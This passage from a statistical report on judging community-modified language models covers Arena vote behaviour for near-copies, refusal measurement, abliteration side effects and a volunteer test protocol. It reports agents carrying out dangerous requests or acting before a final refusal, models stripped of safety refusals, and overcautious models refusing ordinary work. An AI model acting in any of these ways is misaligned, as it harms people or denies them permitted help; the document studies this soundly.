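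One explanation is that near-copies share the features that divide voters. A voter who dislikes bullet points will mark down two unrelated models by different amounts, which adds noise to the comparison. If both models use the same bullet points, the dislike cancels out, and whatever difference remains has more influence on the vote. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in two related models' results, and unrelated models have none in common, then

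$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

and a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The 2025 votes support this explanation, since pairs with more similar wording had more decisive votes. Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out others, such as groups of voters who differ in their liking for a whole family of models.

Versions of one model also tied more often, in 44 percent of votes compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. People comparing versions either see no difference or agree unusually well on which answer is better. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so these two effects partly offset each other, and k for versions falls to 1.19.

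The multiplier stayed above 1 when the researchers dropped each model's first weeks on the site, used only English prompts, or allowed scores to change every week. But the estimate uses 17 pairs of versions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.20 to 1.76. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, with an interval that includes 1.

Correcting for all this hardly changes the ranking, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. When the researchers applied a correction derived from older votes to newer models, the improvement in predicted win rates was too small to confirm. The practical remedy is to compare related models directly. Using their results, Bakshi and colleagues simulated two ways of estimating a new version's win rate over the old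 one. The table shows the typical error of each in percentage points.

| Decisive votes | New version against the old one | New version against other models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

About 260 decisive direct votes bring the typical error down to 3 points. If 44 percent of votes are ties, getting that many takes about 460 votes in total. An error of 3 points is still too large to distinguish a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent, which takes 780 votes. With votes against other models, the error never falls much below 2.5 points, because the formula is slightly wrong for near-copies.

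None of the version pairs compares a parent model with one that outsiders made from it. The closest evidence comes from a separate dataset with randomly assigned comparisons, which includes Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and Tulu 2, a model that an outside institute fine-tuned from Llama 2. Two such pairs gave a multiplier of 1.18, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.41. The multiplier could be larger for a lightly modified model, which has more in common with its parent, but nobody has measured that.

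Similar models can also split the vote in a forum poll with many options. Bakshi and colleagues had four judge models choose among three answers and found that a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer. The effect was small, about enough to raise the dissimilar answer's share against one of the similar pair from 50 to 52.5 percent, and it was weaker still when the researchers compared choices on the same prompt. A poll for the best small model that lists five merges of one popular parent may therefore understate how much people like that family.

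### Modified models on Arena today

Community finetunes were once common on the site. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) included Guanaco and WizardLM, which outsiders had made from Meta's first LLaMA models, and Guanaco-33B scored higher than Google's PaLM chat model. Few community finetunes remained among the 316 models in the February 2026 table. NousResearch, a group that grew out of the hobbyist community, had two entries, both below 260th place. Cognitive Computations, best known for its uncensored Dolphin models, had one, with 1,679 votes. Modified models from larger organizations did better, and the table included several that Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama.

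LMArena rarely adds new community models. Its changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 records hundreds of additions, nearly all from companies and research institutes, and none is a version of someone else's model with the refusals removed. The rules allow such models, since publicly available weights are enough to qualify. But someone has to run the model for visitors while it collects at least 1,000 votes, and LMArena states that it ranks only models with longer-term support.

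There are also too many modified models for the site to test adequately. Between February and November 2026, its total grew by about 440,000 votes a month. 10a Labs counted roughly 338 new safety-modified models a month. Giving each one 1,000 votes would use about three quarters of the site's monthly votes, and 1,000 votes would still be too few to detect most small differences between a model and its parent.

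A user who wants to know whether a merge is better than its parent will usually find only the parent on Arena. The parent's score is a reasonable guide to what the merge started from, but it doesn't measure what the merging or a later 4-bit compression changed. A community could collect its own votes on the few models it cares about most. *RSI Arena* collected its 1,291 usable votes in four days, and a later round sent voters to the closest contests. Nvidia's assistant won 39 of 65 direct comparisons with its nearest agent-trained rival from the first round and lost 18. This is enough to show that voters preferred it, though style control again put the two almost level.

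## How far to trust community judgments of safety-modified models

Arena ranks almost no safety-modified models, so people who want one mostly rely on forum posts, model cards and hobbyist leaderboards. These sources often treat four separate claims as one: that the model no longer refuses, that it is as capable as the original model, that nothing else changed, and that it is safe enough to use. A post that reads "uncensored, zero quality loss" makes only the first two claims, but many readers will infer the other two.

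| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a casual trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer refuses | Many different requests, several runs of each, and a stated definition of refusal | A large change in how often it refuses |
| It is as capable as its parent | Hundreds of questions with checkable answers, put to both models in the same setup | Severe damage |
| Nothing else changed | Tests of behavior that has nothing to do with refusals | Very little |
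| It is safe enough to use | A stated use, an acceptable failure rate, and enough relevant requests to check it | That failures are not very common |

For a model modified to be more cautious, the claim to assess is "it now refuses what it should" rather than "it no longer refuses". Everyday use is an unfair test of such a model because it shows users the drawbacks of caution and almost none of the benefits. If a school adopts one for homework help, pupils will notice every needless refusal, but they rarely send the requests that the extra caution is for. Everyday use is biased in favor of a model with weakened safety behavior, because users enjoy the missing refusals every day and seldom meet a situation in which a refusal would have helped.

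### Counting refusals

A refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, hand-labeled 3,500 Chatbot Arena answers from comparisons in which at least one answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". About 35 percent were refusals, and another 25 percent were disclaimers, which mention a concern or a limitation but still attempt the task. On these answers, an uploader who counted disclaimers as refusals would report a refusal rate about 70 percent higher than one who didn't.

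A model's measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that refusal rates from keyword counts and from a judge model differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model.

The final message can also be misleading when a model uses tools. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Arena's first safety ranking of AI agents. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox without internet access. The models carried out the request in about 15 percent of runs. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model refused in the end but had already taken some action, so someone who read only the last message would count these as ordinary refusals.

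Hobbyist rankings have sometimes rested on very few questions. The UGI Leaderboard, which scores "uncensored general intelligence", has about 1,800 likes on Hugging Face, and in 2026 people were still asking its maker, DontPlanToEnd, to test new modified models. In an older discussion, *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, a commenter inferred that the leaderboard's willingness score came from only 11 questions. If so, a model that scored 9.1 out of 10 lost points on only one question. If the questions are a random sample of what users might ask, 11 out of 11 is compatible with a true willingness rate of 72 to 100 percent, and 10 out of 11 with 59 to 99.8 percent.

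People use the leaderboard's score to predict how a model will respond to their own requests, so the choice of its 11 questions is a source of error. The leaderboard's maker asked what the uncertainty could be about, since every model got the same questions at nearly deterministic settings and usually gave the same answers. That reasoning is fair if the score describes only those questions.

Another user complained that the ranking contradicted their own tests. The ranking gave UnslopNemo v2 a willingness score of 10 and Tiger Gemma v2 a score of 8.5, but UnslopNemo had seemed more censored to the user. The ranking's creator suspected the small number of questions, the system prompt, the chat template or the model settings. All are plausible explanations, and the user posted no details that would help to choose between them.

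Rankings like the *UGI Index* are little help to someone who wants a more cautious model. The index's willingness multiplier lowers a model's rank the more requests the model declines, however good its answers are.

### How users react to refusals

Pasch labeled the answers, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A refusal is ethical if the stated reason is safety, law or morals, and technical if the stated reason is a limitation, such as having no access to current prices.

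| Type of answer | Share of comparisons it won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers won only 36 percent of the time because many votes were ties. Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the question. The classifier labeled 88 percent of test answers correctly, so it mislabeled some refusals, but errors of that size can't explain a gap between 36 and 8 percent.

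These votes are a valid measure of how satisfied people were but a doubtful measure of capability, because a model can gain votes just by refusing less. Suppose a modified model answers exactly as well as its parent but never refuses, while the parent refuses 5 percent of voters' prompts. If voters split evenly on the other prompts and always prefer an answer to a refusal, the modified model wins 52.5 percent of the votes, a lead of about 17 points on Arena's scale. If the parent refuses 20 percent of the prompts, the modified model wins 60 percent and leads by 70 points, even if the parent was right to refuse every time.

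Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar effect in real votes. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete for users who sent risky prompts.

How long people keep chatting is also a biased measure, because a refusal can make them stop. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after the same model answered or refused nearly identical prompts. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. In one of those, users seemed to continue more often after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the same request.

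Users may even prefer a false answer to an honest refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) than with refusals, whether or not the model explained why it was refusing. A modified model that makes up an answer where the original replied "I don't know" could therefore get better reviews.

Replacing human voters with a judge model changes the bias but does not remove it. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that judge models rate ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users do. A safety-modified model could therefore beat its parent in a forum poll and lose to it when a judge model rates the same answers.

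### Testing for equal capability

Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem, as long as the tester reports refusals separately from wrong answers. The difficulty is that finding no difference in a small test doesn't show that two models are equal. Let d be the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and n the number of questions. If gains and losses roughly balance, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about

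$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If d is 10 percent, 20 questions give a margin of 14 percentage points, so a modified model that scores the same as its parent could still be much worse. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 430 questions. A user who writes "just as smart as the original" after an evening of chatting has usually ruled out only a severe loss of ability.

### Changes unrelated to refusals

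The claim that nothing else changed is the hardest to check, because a tester would have to test every other behavior. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked at models' stock market predictions, which there is no obvious reason to expect to change, and found several changes.

The study compared two parent models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, with versions that one uploader had modified to remove refusals. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions (60 companies over 18 weeks, with 5 repeats), for a total of 21,600.

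This task gives a model nothing to refuse, and the two parent models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so a drop in refusals can't explain any difference between a modified model and its parent. Whether a share price rises in a given week is close to a coin flip, so a model that bets on more rises is more optimistic rather than better informed. All four models received identical prompts and ran uncompressed with the same software and settings. The table shows how each modified model differed from its parent.

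| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

Both modified models were more optimistic than their parents, as Fafuła had predicted in a plan registered before the main test. Polish shares rose during the period, but the parent and modified models were tested on the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen).

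Removing refusals moved Gemma's and Qwen's confidence in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16 to 30 percent, while Qwen became more confident. This is evidence against the idea that removing refusals simply makes a model bolder. The results on confidence and wording are more tentative than the one on optimism. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because hardly any decisions fell in that range, and Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run.

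A modified model can make different decisions from its parent without being less capable, at least by the measures used here. All four models formatted every answer correctly, and the two Qwen models did equally well on every instruction-following check. None of the four showed any skill at predicting prices.

Fafuła also had to discard two sets of misleading results. An early pilot compared 4-bit copies compressed with different tools. The modified copy no longer made low-confidence decisions, which suggested that removing refusals eliminates them. In the clean test, the modified Gemma made more of them than its parent model. The pilot's bets were also unstable. Across five repeats, 45 percent of cases included both a rise and a fall, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the clean test. Fafuła attributes most of this to the compression and a more complicated prompt.

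The second problem was an outdated chat template that came with the modified Gemma. It put the standing instruction in brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes, much like the fault that affected Kimi K2 in vLLM. Fafuła found the problem by checking the token sequences, discarded all of that model's decisions and collected them again with the parent's template. Among large companies, the optimism gap then widened to 14.3 points, so the faulty template had apparently hidden part of the effect. Anyone who runs that model with the template in its repository is judging the modification and the template together.

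The study is a draft paper by one independent researcher. It covers one uploader's models, one role, one language (Polish) and one set of sampling settings, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks. Fafuła argues that the direction of the confidence shift must depend on the parent model, since the same uploader modified both models. But the uploader's exact procedure is not public, and it may have differed between the two. The study also has no control model changed by a similar amount for another reason, so we can't tell whether the optimism comes from removing refusals or from any edit of that size, though anyone who downloads the model gets it in either case.

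A vibe test would almost certainly miss these shifts. If the parent model bets on a rise half the time, a tester needs about 260 independent decisions from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 12.2 percentage points, and about 710 for a difference of 7.4 points.

### Scoring harmful and harmless requests together

Whether a model is safe enough depends partly on which requests it refuses. In this invented example, each model receives equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

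| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Refusal rate over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Weakened version | 15% | 99% | 8% |
| Cautious version A | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| Cautious version B | 98% | 30% | 84% |

Version A improves on the parent in both respects, although its overall refusal rate is slightly higher. Version B blocks no more harmful requests than version A and is useless for most ordinary work. An uploader who published only the refusal rate for harmful requests would make the two look equally good.

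The XSTest benchmark has 450 prompts, which pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The benchmark could still reveal a large change between a modified model and its parent.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer option, the Safety Index, on December 1. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same kind that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, so the score measures the model rather than a provider's safeguards. One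 of the index's five tests checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response often depends on judgment or context, though a school might care a great deal about them. A single combined score can rise because a model refuses more harmful requests or because it answers more harmless ones, so communities that run their own tests should publish both rates.

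### Failures that casual use misses

If a model fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.6 percent chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. When no failures occur, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the failure rate, using the same method as for a few favorite prompts, is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of trials.

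| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 60 | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.12% |

A model with no failures in 60 trials could therefore still have a true failure rate of 5 percent. At that rate, a website with 10,000 relevant requests a day would have 500 failures daily.

Casual use is an even weaker test, because most conversations never involve the risk. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 200 involves a dangerous combination of chemicals, and the model gives bad advice on a tenth of those. Someone who sends 60 ordinary prompts has a 3 percent chance of seeing a failure, compared with 99.8 percent for someone who sends 60 different prompts about dangerous combinations.

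Repeating one prompt does not show how a model responds to others. 凤凰网 reports that in Arena's agent test, the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out dangerous requests in 44.2 percent of runs. If every request had the same chance of being carried out on every run, the model would have carried out 95 percent of them at least once in five tries. The actual share was 68.3 percent, because the model complied with some requests nearly every time and with others almost never.

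Running the same request several times is useful for checking that request, because refusals of borderline requests often flip from run to run. Across all 15 models, the share of requests that a model carried out rose from about 15 percent with one try to 28.8 percent with five, so someone who tries once and gets a refusal has learned little about what a persistent user would get. A correlation of roughly 0.5 between runs of the same request would produce these numbers. At that correlation, the formula for effective sample size gives 12 prompts with five runs each the value of about 20 independent trials instead of 60.

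### A community test against the parent model

Suppose an uploader says that a modified model has lost its parent's needless refusals and is otherwise unchanged. Five volunteers want to check this, and a sixth person, the coordinator, runs the models but doesn't judge the answers. They could proceed like this:

1. The group writes down what counts as a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer, and how large a change would matter to them, before anyone sees a result.
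2. The coordinator downloads uncompressed files for both models, or compresses both with the same tool, and records the file hashes. Both models use the parent's chat template, and the coordinator confirms that a sample conversation produces the same token numbers for each.
3. Both models run in the same version of the same software, at the temperature and top-p that the parent's maker recommends. Each repeated run gets a new random seed.
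4. The volunteers agree on shared prompts. They write the ordinary tasks themselves, 20 each, so that no one person's favorites dominate. They take the requests that a model should refuse from a published safety benchmark, and they don't repost the answers.
5. For the open-ended tasks, the coordinator removes the models' names and puts the two answers in random order. A few extra pairs contain two answers from the parent. If the volunteers consistently favor one side in those, something is wrong with the procedure.

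The results below are invented. Each percentage is an average over all runs, and the last column gives the modified model's change from its parent in percentage points.

| Prompts | Runs per model | Parent | Modified model | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with checkable answers | 3 | 71% correct | 69% correct | −2 (−7 to +3) |
| 60 harmless requests that sound dangerous | 5 | 78% answered | 97% answered | +19 (+10 to +28) |
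| 60 requests that a model should refuse | 5 | 93% refused | 12% refused | −81 (−90 to −72) |
| 100 yes-or-no judgment calls | 5 | 52% "yes" | 60% "yes" | +8 (+1 to +15) |

To calculate the intervals, the coordinator averages the runs for each prompt, subtracts the parent's average from the modified model's, and finds the standard deviation s of these differences. The margin of error is then

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{\text{number of prompts}}}$$

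The example assumes s is 0.25 for the checkable questions and 0.35 for the rest. The formula divides by the number of prompts, not the number of answers, because runs of the same prompt are not independent.

The uploader was right about needless refusals, but a user who tried only harmless prompts would not have learned that the model also stopped refusing most of the requests it should refuse. The model still refused 12 percent of those requests, so "it no longer refuses" would be an exaggeration.

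The volunteers can rule out a collapse in capability but not a loss of up to 7 points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 270 questions with three runs each.

The judgment calls are questions without a correct answer, such as whether a business plan deserves a loan, and they serve the same purpose as Fafuła's share prices. The modified model answered "yes" to these questions more often, so the claim that nothing else changed is probably false. If the difference had been close to zero, the volunteers could have concluded only that this kind of decision had not changed much.

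For the blind comparison, each model answers 100 open-ended tasks twice, which makes 200 pairs. Two of the five volunteers judge each pair, with ties allowed, so each volunteer gives 80 verdicts. If the modified model receives 54 percent of the votes, counting ties as half, and s is again 0.35, the interval runs from 47 to 61 percent, so there may be no difference between the models. This result would be unsurprising, because it takes many votes to tell near-copies apart. The group should also publish the percentage of each volunteer's votes that went to the modified model, so that readers can look for the volunteer whose needs are closest to theirs.

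Two volunteers also label each of the 1,200 answers in the refusal tests. The group reports how often their labels differ, because even the verdicts of judge models given written instructions differ on which borderline answers are unsafe. At ten seconds per label and two minutes per comparison, each person works for about four hours. Generating the models' 3,200 answers takes a little over a day at half a minute each.

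Whether the modified model is safe enough depends on who will use it. A novelist working alone might accept these results, but a school should not. If the group were testing a more cautious model for that school, it could use the harmless requests to check whether pupils could still get their work done. Even if the model refused all 60 harmful requests on every run, its failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 6 percent. The school would need several hundred different requests to lower that limit to about 1 percent.
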